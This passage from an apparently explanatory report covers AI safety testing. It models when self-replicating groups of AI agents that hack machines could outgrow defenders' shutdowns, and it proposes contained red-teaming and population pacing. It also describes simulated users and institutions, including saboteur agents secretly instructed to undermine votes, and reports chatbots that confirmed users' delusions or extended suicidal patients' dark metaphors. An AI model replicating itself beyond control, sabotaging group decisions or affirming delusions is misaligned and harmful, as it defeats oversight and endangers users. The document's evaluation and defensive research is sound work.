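The population breaks even when $\kappa p(N)=\mu$, which means that $p_{\text{crit}}=\mu/\kappa$. At that point $N$ equals $N_{\text{crit}}$, so:

$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}=R \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\times R^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{where } R=\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{crit}}}$$

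The threshold exists only if $\kappa$ is greater than $\mu$. Otherwise the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to break even. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The ratio $R$ is $0.90/0.80=1.125$. Raising it to the power $1/0.035$ gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. The laboratory's 16 agents would die out, but 500 of the same agents would be expected to multiply.

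### How far to trust the estimate

The example uses made-up numbers, and small changes to them can change the threshold a lot. The threshold is especially sensitive to the collaboration gain, which appears in the exponent as $1/\beta$, so halving the gain squares the factor of 28.9.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| $\beta$ is 0.07 | 86 |
| $\beta$ is 0.0175 | 13,400 |
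| The 16 agents succeed 5% of the time | 2,170 |
| The 16 agents succeed 18% of the time | 32 |
| Losses double, so the agents need to succeed 40% of the time | 1.7 million |

Sampling error alone could produce the two changes in the success rate. If the 16 agents succeed in 10 of 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 18%. Measuring $\beta$ is even harder. Moving from 16 agents to 64 raises the predicted success rate from 10% to 14.3% if $\beta$ is 0.035, but to 12.2% if it is 0.0175. Reliably telling these two values of $\beta$ apart would take about 2,000 attempts by groups of 64, even if the rate for 16 agents were known exactly.

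Real measurements vary this much too. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, $\beta$ ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With those two values, the critical size in the worked example would be about 1,800 and 88, respectively. On a test of difficult web searches, $\beta$ was between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit used only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from these fits.

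The threshold is also an average, which can mislead when the whole group succeeds or fails together. Suppose that a success adds as many agents as there were at the start of the interval, and that 20% of the starting number drop out every interval. At the threshold, the population grows by 80% in one interval out of five and shrinks by 20% in the other four. The average over many populations stays level, but a population with exactly one success in five intervals ends up 26% smaller. A typical population would keep growing only above about 7,800 agents. A smaller one could still grow if it happened to succeed early, so neither the threshold nor 7,800 is a safe limit.

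### Where the assumptions may fail

The theory assumes that the share of agents lost does not depend on the size of the population. But defenders are more likely to notice a large population and may then shut down many agents at once, so the share could rise with size. It could also fall if some agents specialise in hiding the others. The table suggests that faster shutdowns would help greatly, but the figures are so sensitive that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

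It also assumes that agents never run short of computers to take over. In the formula, a success by 10,000 agents adds 1,000 times as many members as a success by ten. That is reasonable if the agents have found a flaw that opens a huge number of machines, but if they have found only one company's password, they will run out of machines and growth will stop.

Another assumption is that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the OpenAI results, 16 agents working on exploits wrote only about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent. This is some evidence against the assumption, though tokens are a poor measure of useful work. Crawley and Tanaka calculate what would happen if the assumption were wrong. If work levels off as the group grows past about 1,500 agents, the critical size in their example rises to about 550, and no population could grow if $\beta$ were below about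 0.026. If agents interfere with one another so much that total work eventually falls, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

Engineers can sometimes remove the bottlenecks that appear as agents are added. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The researchers then gave each agent its own virtual machine and added a shared database, and 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A tester who had treated the first limit as permanent would have underestimated how many agents could run by at least a factor of ten.

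The shape of the success curve is the weakest part of the theory. Crawley and Tanaka support it with the software-rebuilding results of Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's results on mathematics problems, and a UK government study of cyberattacks. None of the three measures whether a group can add working members to itself, and the last two do not clearly vary the number of agents. The software results also do not follow a single curve closely. Fitting the formula to the average scores for 1 and 8 agents gives a $\beta$ of about 0.008, and fitting it to those for 8 and 32 gives 0.055. In the worked example, the first value gives a critical size of 26 million and the second gives 135.

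The theory shows that a threshold could exist and that testing a small group could miss it. It does not show that any present population of agents is near a threshold, and nobody has observed one taking off in this way. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The tasks are different, so the gap isn't evidence of danger, but the published results provide very little evidence of what 10,000 agents could do if they turned to hacking. Anthropic's search for software flaws used 45 agents, but a single group size cannot show how success changes with size.

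### A procedure for testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red-teaming and population pacing. Ecological red-teaming means measuring, in a controlled setting, how well groups of different sizes can add members, how many members a success adds, and how quickly defenders remove them. Population pacing means increasing the number of agents gradually and keeping deployments below the estimated threshold. The paper gives no list of sizes or rule for stopping, so what follows is one way to carry out the proposals.

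Group sizes should rise by a constant multiple, because in the theory each doubling reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. Groups of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 would show how the chance of failure changes with group size better than groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The agents' task should be to start another working agent on practice machines inside a sealed network, using planted passwords and security flaws. The new agent must be able to start others too, or the test will count copies that can't start more agents.

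At each size, testers should record the success rate, the number of agents added per existing agent, the share removed in each interval, and the total compute used. They should also run the same number of agents with no way to communicate. If additions per agent rise with group size only when agents can communicate, collaboration is the likely cause. Testers need to confirm that the isolated agents cannot communicate, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident turned an internal service into a message board. They should also check for shared bottlenecks, because a failure caused by a full disk is not evidence that the group is harmless.

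Before each increase, testers should use the results from smaller groups to predict the next result, and write the prediction down. In the software experiment, extrapolating from the scores for one and eight agents would have given 21.6% for 32 agents, but the actual score was 26.5%. A miss like that means the curve has changed and the estimated threshold is unreliable. Testers should then pause and test group sizes in between.

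Testers should stop altogether if any agent gets out of the sealed network, or if the highest plausible rate of additions comes within a set margin of the lowest plausible rate of losses. Somebody has to choose that margin before the test begins. A factor of two, for instance, would stop the test when additions might be half of losses. That would rule out going beyond the 16 agents in Crawley and Tanaka's example, which is reasonable given how uncertain the threshold is. If the testers never reach a stopping point, the largest size they tested is a better limit for deployment than a threshold calculated from a curve.

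Testing has to start again with each new model. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size in the example would fall from 463 to about 90, and a deployment of 200 agents would then exceed it. New tools, larger computing budgets or a better shared memory could have the same effect, so they also require a new test.

These tests are expensive. According to *Worse Together*, one pass through its 74 scenarios with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, and most researchers cannot yet afford such work. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small, cheaper pilot to estimate how many members of a larger team contribute independent evidence. That could help testers choose which sizes to pay for, but a pilot with eight agents would have missed most of the improvement that Zhan and colleagues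 found with 32. The developers that run thousands of agents are best placed to test the largest groups, and Crawley and Tanaka ask them to make the results available for oversight.

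## Simulating users and institutions

Most of the agents described so far acted as themselves. Testers can also instruct a model to play a person, such as a lonely teenager or a voter, and use it in place of a human participant. To test with real people whether a companion chatbot draws isolated users away from their friends, its makers would have to recruit isolated people, follow them for months and risk harming some of them. A simulation could cover three months in a day or two without harming anyone. It can also cover events that have not happened yet, such as the release of a new version or an election in which agents run half the accounts on a social network. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) makes a similar case for simulating patients, since recruiting some groups for live tests is difficult or slow and raises ethical problems.

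Simulated people may not behave like real ones, and this matters more when more of the test is artificial. If a simulated user talks to a company's actual chatbot, the replies are real, and one that encourages self-harm is a fault whoever receives it. If testers simulate a whole electorate, only the voting rules are real, so the results depend more on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

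### Building a simulation

The makers of the companion chatbot would start by drawing simulated users who match the real ones in age, circumstances, writing style and reasons for using the app. Small groups at risk need extra members. Suppose that 0.15% of the chatbot's users are heavily attached to it, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and that the makers create 500 attached users and 500 others. If the harm appears in 50 of the attached users and one of the others, the raw rate is 5.1%. Weighting each group by its share of real users gives a much lower figure:

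$$0.0015\times\frac{50}{500}+0.9985\times\frac{1}{500}\approx 0.2\%$$

Nearly all of that comes from the single case among the 500 ordinary users. The makers would need to simulate many more ordinary users before trusting it, even if simulated users behaved exactly like real ones.

Each simulated user also needs a memory of earlier conversations and a few states, such as loneliness, trust in the chatbot and time spent with friends. A model updates these after every conversation. It also writes events between conversations, such as problems at work, family visits or bad weather, so that the user has more than the chatbot to react to.

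If the suspected harm comes from a person's own use, each simulated user can talk to the chatbot separately for 90 simulated evenings. If the harm passes between people, the testers have to connect the users in a network, so that a neglected friend can complain, give up or download the app too.

The testers then run the simulation twice, once with the stress, such as a new version of the chatbot that takes users' side more often, and once without it. Both runs should start with the same users in the same states. The run without the stress is essential because a model asked to write three months in the life of a lonely person may write a story of decline whatever the chatbot does.

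### Simulated users of one assistant

Most safety tests use fixed messages, which are poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over repeated use. Fixed messages also represent only one kind of user, but real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to these differences. When a judge labels a reply manipulative, that does not show that the reply changed anyone's decision.

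Critics of fixed tests therefore want interactive ones. Testers would design scenarios around people's reasons for using a product, let conversations develop over several sessions, and measure changes in users' beliefs, mood or behaviour. If experiments with people showed that a particular model behaviour caused harm, testers could return to cheap fixed tests that count how often it occurs. Simulation allows long conversations and varied users, but a simulated user has no real beliefs or moods to measure.

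In the 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that current safety training treats the user as a static environment, when real users adapt to the model and pick whatever works best against it. Someone whose request fails will rephrase it, and someone who finds that a chatbot agrees more readily with upset people may start to sound upset. Jaques proposes training in which models adapt to one another, and reports a red-teaming procedure that can produce a provably safe model. Such a guarantee depends on how the training defines attacks and harms. Jaques's argument gives testers a reason to use simulated users who react to what the assistant writes.

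*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim et al., 2024) is an early test of this sort. Simulated users talked to AI agents that had simulated tools, and neither side knew the other's goals. In one scenario, a user tried to get a medical agent to prescribe a controlled drug without verification. The researchers found safety risks in 62% of cases across over 8,000 simulations of 132 scenarios. Multi-turn conversations revealed up to three times as many risks as single-message tests. Well-meaning users often helped the agents avoid harm by giving them information, while malicious users talked them into causing harm.

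The researchers chose scenarios in which safety was at stake, so the 62% is not an estimate for real use. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, are also long out of date. GPT-4o simulated the users, produced the tools' responses and graded the results, but the overall trends were the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced it as user and grader. Human annotators found the simulated users believable in 92 of 100 episodes. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often real users would behave the same way.

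In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) began with 18 real cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious psychological harm, including suicide and psychosis. GPT-5 turned each case into five scenarios for each of 24 demographic groups, 2,160 in all. The researchers prepared the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse, and sent them to four AI models. Of the replies that GPT-5-mini graded, it classified about 37% as making further harm more likely.

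Because every model received the same messages, differences between their replies are easy to interpret. But the simulated users got worse no matter what the models wrote, so the study could not show whether a better reply would have stopped the decline. The grader also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could miss replies that were harmful only because of what came before, which is the kind of harm that long conversations are supposed to reveal.

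### Fifteen patients and six therapists

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients who did react. The 15 patients had alcohol use disorder and covered five types of drinker at three stages of readiness to change. Each of six therapists conducted 30 courses of treatment, with up to four weekly sessions in each. The more common types of drinker received more courses. For instance, young adults, who made up 31.5% of people with alcohol dependence in an earlier survey, received nine of the 30.

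Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played every patient. It interpreted each message from the therapist in light of the patient's beliefs and updated ten scores, from 1 to 5, for states such as hopelessness and craving. It then wrote down why the scores had changed, chose how the patient would cope and replied. A patient who believed that nothing could help might take advice to stop drinking altogether as an impossible demand, and their hopelessness would rise from 4 to 5. Between sessions, the model wrote a journal of the patient's week and decided whether anything had gone wrong, such as a relapse, growing conflict with other people or a suicide attempt.

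One therapist was ChatGPT with almost no instructions. Two others were ChatGPT and Gemini with instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The fourth was a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. For comparison, the researchers added a deliberately cruel chatbot and a US government booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments. The cruel chatbot lost every patient after one session, which confirmed that the test could detect very bad treatment. Because patients dropped out or died, only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place.

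| Therapist | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, almost no instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The booklet's results cast doubt on all these totals. Over 30 courses of treatment, each lasting a month or less, it had 489 adverse outcomes, or about 16 per course, and four courses ended in suicide. People would have noticed if a real booklet had results this bad. Even the chatbot with the fewest adverse outcomes had about seven per course. Either the simulated patients were much more fragile than real ones, or the model picked too many misfortunes when the researchers asked it to choose plausible ones for each week.

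Steenstra and colleagues' checks on their simulated patients were weaker than they look. The patients' answers to clinical questionnaires closely matched their assigned scores, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the researchers had told each patient how hopeless it was, so this mainly shows that the model could follow instructions. Six health professionals and three graduate students also read transcripts and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the patient could be mistaken for a real one. Their average rating was 3.47, only a little above neutral.

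Comparisons between therapists are somewhat more reliable than the totals, because all of them saw the same patients. ChatGPT assessed the risk of suicide and other crises more often when it was instructed to use motivational interviewing, but its patients also had more adverse outcomes. The instructions might have a real drawback, or simulated patients might respond to this style of counselling differently from real ones, and researchers cannot tell which from the simulation. Gemini did better than ChatGPT with the same instructions, but a Gemini model also played the patients, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with patients played by another developer's model.

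The transcripts provide the best evidence. In one conversation, a simulated patient described depression as a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot kept suggesting ways to move through the water until the patient wrote that there was no "me" left. In another, the chatbot went along with a simulated patient's comparison of themselves to rubbish, and the patient died by suicide after the session. This doesn't show that a real patient would have died. But the chatbot did write those replies, and its makers could work on its habit of extending a patient's darkest metaphors without knowing how common that habit is.

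Counting only crises would have been misleading. The cruel chatbot had fewer recorded self-harm crises than Character.AI, probably because its patients left before they had one.

### Simulated institutions

A simulated institution lets testers attack a process, such as voting or peer review, that nobody could safely attack in real life. In one preliminary experiment, ten agents spent 30 rounds deciding how to invest shared resources, guided by noisy signals from a prediction market. Under the three voting systems tested, the agents either all voted on every decision, elected representatives to decide, or delegated their votes according to performance (liquid democracy). Between 0% and 90% of the agents had secret instructions to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable.

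Despite their instructions, the saboteurs drifted towards cooperating with the group, and the voting systems broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the agents. This could mean that the systems were robust or just that the attack was weak. The experimenters acknowledge this ambiguity and present the work as a demonstration of the method.

A simple calculation shows that more determined saboteurs could ruin a majority vote well before they had a majority themselves. Suppose ten agents choose between two options by majority vote and toss a coin if they tie. Each honest agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each saboteur always votes for the worse option. With no saboteurs, the group chooses correctly about 90% of the time. This falls to 68% with two saboteurs, 49% with three and 27% with four.

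Testers could run the same comparison inside the simulation by replacing the model-driven saboteurs with a short program that always votes for the worst option. If the program did far more damage than the models, the testers would know they had not yet tested the voting system properly. They should also record each saboteur's vote in every round, since a saboteur that has started to cooperate no longer counts as an attacker.

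Other simulations are much larger. OASIS, a 2024 simulation of social media, has one million agents, and researchers have used it to study polarisation and herd effects, in which people copy the crowd. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites OASIS as an example of work that compares simulated outcomes with patterns in real data.

A large simulation helps when a test involves something that a small group cannot contain, such as a rare type of user or a rumour that has to cross many communities. But adding agents does not make them more like people. A million agents running on one model share its biases, and a large group can make a bias more certain to prevail, as when Tanaka's groups of 800 agents settled on "cat" every time. So repeated runs of a huge simulation might agree closely even if they are all wrong.

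Larger simulations also take more computation to check. Suppose each agent makes a decision in 30% of 15 rounds. Running each of two versions 30 times would take about 27,000 decisions with 100 agents, but 270 million with a million agents. A researcher who can do only one large run will be tempted to trust the result from a single model and a single description of the users.

### How a bullet list changed the outcome

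Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, showed why that is risky. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. When the researchers rewrote these instructions from a paragraph into a bullet list, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The same rewrite changed cooperation by only about 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2.

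Both papers also tested a version laid out as a table, and the later *Butterfly Effect* paper gives slightly different figures. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. Each entry below is the change in cooperation from the paragraph version, in percentage points.

| Model | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
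| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The wording changed along with the layout. The paragraph ended with an instruction to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet list had a separate line about being strategic and competitive, which might have encouraged betrayal. This extra emphasis cannot explain GPT-5.2's result by itself, because the table contained the same line and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the paragraph. It might explain Gemini's result, since the list and the table had nearly the same effect on Gemini.

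Testing the agents one at a time would have wrongly suggested that the table affected cooperation more than the bullet list did. Against four simple programmed opponents, the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points and the table changed it by 59. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the bullet list had by far the larger effect and the table had hardly any. Interaction can enlarge a small difference or remove a big one, so testers have to check the group's result directly.

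### Auditing a simulation

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a robustness audit for checking whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the simulation. It covers design choices at three levels. The agent level includes the model, the agents' personalities and what they remember. The interaction level includes who can contact whom, when, and what they can do. The system level includes the shape of the network, the rules for recommending posts, and the size and composition of the population. The audit also covers representation, by presenting the same information in another form, as with the bullet list.

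The testers preregister the claim, the changes they will try and the result that would overturn the claim. They also decide whether each change corresponds to a difference in the real world. People differ in how many friends they have, so a result that depends on that number may still be true of some people. But a result that depends on whether a personality description is formatted as a bullet list isn't reliable evidence about people, because the formatting doesn't correspond to any difference between them.

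The makers of the companion chatbot might use a network simulation to support the claim that their new version reduces users' contact with friends by at least 10% over three months. They could audit it like this:

| Part of the audit | What the makers change | Real-world difference? | If the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which model plays the users | No | The claim may be a quirk of one model |
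| Interaction | Whether friends can phone a user who has gone quiet | Yes | The claim applies only to people whose friends do not call |
| System | Whether users begin with two friends or ten | Yes | The claim applies only to people with one kind of social life |
| Representation | Whether profiles are paragraphs, lists or tables | No | The makers should drop the claim |

The audit has four possible verdicts. If the reduction stays above 10% in every version and the tests are precise enough, the claim is robust. If the reduction disappears only when friends can phone, the claim is limited in scope, and the makers could respond by having the chatbot encourage people to call their friends. If it disappears when the profiles are rewritten as lists, the claim is implementation-sensitive. If there are too few runs to tell, the audit is inconclusive.

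An audit can easily be inconclusive if it sets no threshold for the outcome it tests for, a problem the makers' 10% limit avoids. Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social-media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation to test whether an echo chamber formed. With GPT-5.2, writing the users' profiles in prose instead of bullet lists raised the share of replies and reposts between opinion groups by about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had not said how much clustering would count as an echo chamber, so they could not decide whether the change had removed one.

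Audits also need repeating. In their first paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 users more posts strengthened the clustering, while making users more active had no significant effect. In the later paper, the number of posts shown had almost no effect, but activity had a significant effect.

Nobody can try every combination, and Ye and colleagues accept that small laboratories could not afford to. They ask for more checks as claims become more ambitious. Testers who only want ideas about what might go wrong should at least show that a result does not depend on one prompt, one random start or one model. Claims about why something happens need more checks, and claims about which policy to adopt need the most. This approach seems sensible, and it suits red teams, which often need only ideas about what might go wrong.

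A result can hold across different models, layouts and networks and still be false. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they could make the same mistake about how, say, old people use chatbots. Only data about real old people would reveal the error.

### Comparing simulated people with real ones

The largest comparison among these studies used τ-bench, a test in which an agent carries out tasks for a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration or vagueness, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave kinder feedback.

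The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an attempt to make simulated users more realistic by training simulators on real conversations. Assistants appeared to perform substantially worse with these users. The survey also reports that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others. This is a serious problem for anyone who simulates a group because its members are hard to recruit, since that group may be among those imitated least faithfully.

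A comparison of averages can hide large errors. A better measure sorts tasks into groups by how often agents succeed with simulated users, then averages the gaps between simulated and real success. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, and agents succeed at rate $s_b$ with simulated users and $h_b$ with real ones, the calibration error is:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert s_b-h_b\rvert$$

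*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a calibration error of 15.1 percentage points with participants from the United States, the group the researchers had expected the simulators to imitate best. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with real people. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with real people. If those two groups of tasks are the same size, the overall success rates are 30% with simulated users and about 35% with real people, which looks fairly close, but the calibration error for the two groups is 25.9 points.

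*SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. Simulators with profiles of the users' backgrounds and writing styles produced ratings that had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's own. That may be good enough to choose between two tutoring assistants, but the simulators could still rate every conversation too highly, because rank correlation measures only the order of the ratings. A simulator that works for tutoring may also be poor at simulating someone in despair.

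The errors run in both directions. Simulated customers made agents look too good, while the simulated patients in Steenstra and colleagues' study had an implausible number of disasters. Testers therefore cannot correct for simulation by adjusting every result by the same amount.

The makers of the companion chatbot could check their simulation by asking volunteers to use the chatbot for two weeks and creating simulated users with the same backgrounds. They could then compare how often each group disagrees with the chatbot, skips an evening or mentions seeing a friend. The comparison should cover the spread of behaviour and the groups at risk as well as the averages. If they use some volunteers' data to improve the simulated users, they should keep other volunteers' data for the final check.

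Testers should also check whether simulated users react to changes as people do. If real users talk to the chatbot less when it becomes less agreeable, simulated users should cut down by a similar amount. This matters more than matching the starting level of use, because the purpose of the simulation is to predict the effect of a new version. Splitting the volunteers into two random halves and comparing them shows how close a match to expect. If the halves differ by 5 points, it is unreasonable to require simulated users to come within 2.

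Accurate predictions for two weeks would not prove that the simulation is accurate for the third month, and its makers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot drives people to suicide. They can still check its predictions about some of the milder steps that would lead to suicide, using records of real use or trials with volunteers. A clinician's opinion that a transcript seems realistic is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction about real people.

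Without any comparison to humans, a simulation can identify possible failures but not how often they occur. The 62% in *HAICOSYSTEM*, the 37% of harmful replies and the 16 adverse outcomes per reader of a booklet all depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, how the simulated people behaved and how a model graded or counted the results. Running more simulations would make these figures more precise but not more accurate. Each failure should be reported with its transcript, the conditions that produced it and the number of audited versions in which it happened again. That number indicates how easily other testers can reproduce the failure, not how many users will encounter it.

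If the assistant is real, its makers can act on the list immediately by replaying the conversation and changing how the assistant replies. A failure in a simulated institution is only a hypothesis about real ones. If simulated saboteurs learned to vote honestly until others delegated votes to them, an organisation that uses liquid democracy would have good reason to check its records for this, but no reason yet to abandon the system.

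A simulation that finds no harm is even weaker evidence. Finding no harm among 3,000 simulated users does not show that harm affects at most one in 1,000 real users, because the rule of three, which would give that limit, requires a random sample of real use.

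## Estimating how often harm occurs in real conversations

The companion chatbot's makers need records of real use to learn whether it turns ten people a week against their friends or ten thousand. There are too many records for people to read them all, and most users would not want strangers reading their conversations. Large developers therefore have models read the conversations and show staff only counts and summaries.

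### Counting a harm without reading the conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. An analysis of this kind has seven steps:

1. The developer defines the harm in terms that a model can apply. In one Clio study, the scale ran from 1 to 5 according to how concerning a conversation was.
2. It draws a random sample. Clio's published results leave out business customers, so they don't cover the apps that other firms build on Claude.
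3. A cheap filter removes irrelevant conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Claude picked out conversations about American politics.
4. A more capable model grades what is left.
5. People label some conversations themselves, and the developer compares their labels with the model's grades.
6. Clio groups similar conversations. A model summarises each one without private details, and software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then clusters those with similar numbers.
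7. A model describes each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

The fifth step is the easiest to skimp on. When Tamkin and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers, they treated a model's scores as the truth. The comparison was still useful because it showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But two models can make the same mistakes, so human labels are needed even when the models agree.

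Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 invented chats into the right broad category, which shows that it can recognise topics but doesn't establish whether it can recognise harm. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private data reached the final clusters. That is encouraging but doesn't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries like these. The privacy rules also remove small clusters, so a harm that affects only a handful of accounts will never appear as its own cluster.

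People still read some conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and can trace results to accounts, and a few authorised staff may read what Clio flags. In this way, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team at OpenAI reads disturbing messages and cannot keep up.

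### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The most detailed public study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examines how often Claude might leave people less able to run their own lives. It defines someone as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, which would distort their view of reality. It might press them to put jobs before wildlife when they care more about wildlife, which would distort their value judgement. Or they might send a public comment it drafted that misstates their position, which would distort their action.

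A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures whether a conversation is the kind that could have these effects. It also measures four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely. For instance, trusting a doctor's authority is usually sensible.

The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%, for Claude Opus 4.5 to grade as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary, and some are approximate readings from a chart.

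| Measure | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
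| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in acute crisis or can barely cope | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment (amplifying) | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying) | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user treats Claude as a master or a god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

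The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's chart). The paper reports roughly 5% each for society and culture and for health. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but its rate was below 1%. An average over all of Claude's traffic would therefore badly understate the risk for a product that gives relationship advice.

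In the summaries of flagged conversations, reality distortion came mostly from Claude endorsing what users already believed, and much less from making things up. Some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations tended to escalate. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send to a partner usually stayed at much the same level. In all three kinds, users generally sought out the answers and seldom objected to them.

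### Potential harm and actual harm

Anthropic's summary describes severe potential as a state in which the user's judgement is "fundamentally compromised". The wording implies that the user was harmed, though the grader may have seen only Claude agreeing with a delusion. The user might have then left the conversation and got sensible advice from a friend.

Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases of actual value judgement distortion.

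The researchers point out that these rates probably miss many cases, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot. But the rates are not a firm minimum, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for checking the grader on actual harm, and none for checking it on value judgements. A transcript also cannot show whether Claude caused the belief.

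Much of the difficulty comes from assessing each conversation separately. Many of the severe cases in the summaries are dozens or hundreds of exchanges long. Someone who opens a new chat for every question could depend on Claude just as heavily without any single conversation rating above mild.

Single transcripts also don't show how many people are involved. A thousand flagged conversations could come from a thousand users or from fifty. The study calculated its margins of error as if every conversation were independent, so they are too narrow if the same users appear repeatedly. Linking each user's conversations under a code number would help with both problems, but it would be more intrusive because a long history is much easier to connect to a real person.

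### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

To validate the grader, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven measures, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

A grading error of one severity level can also change the headline rates substantially. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If the grader mistakenly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe total.

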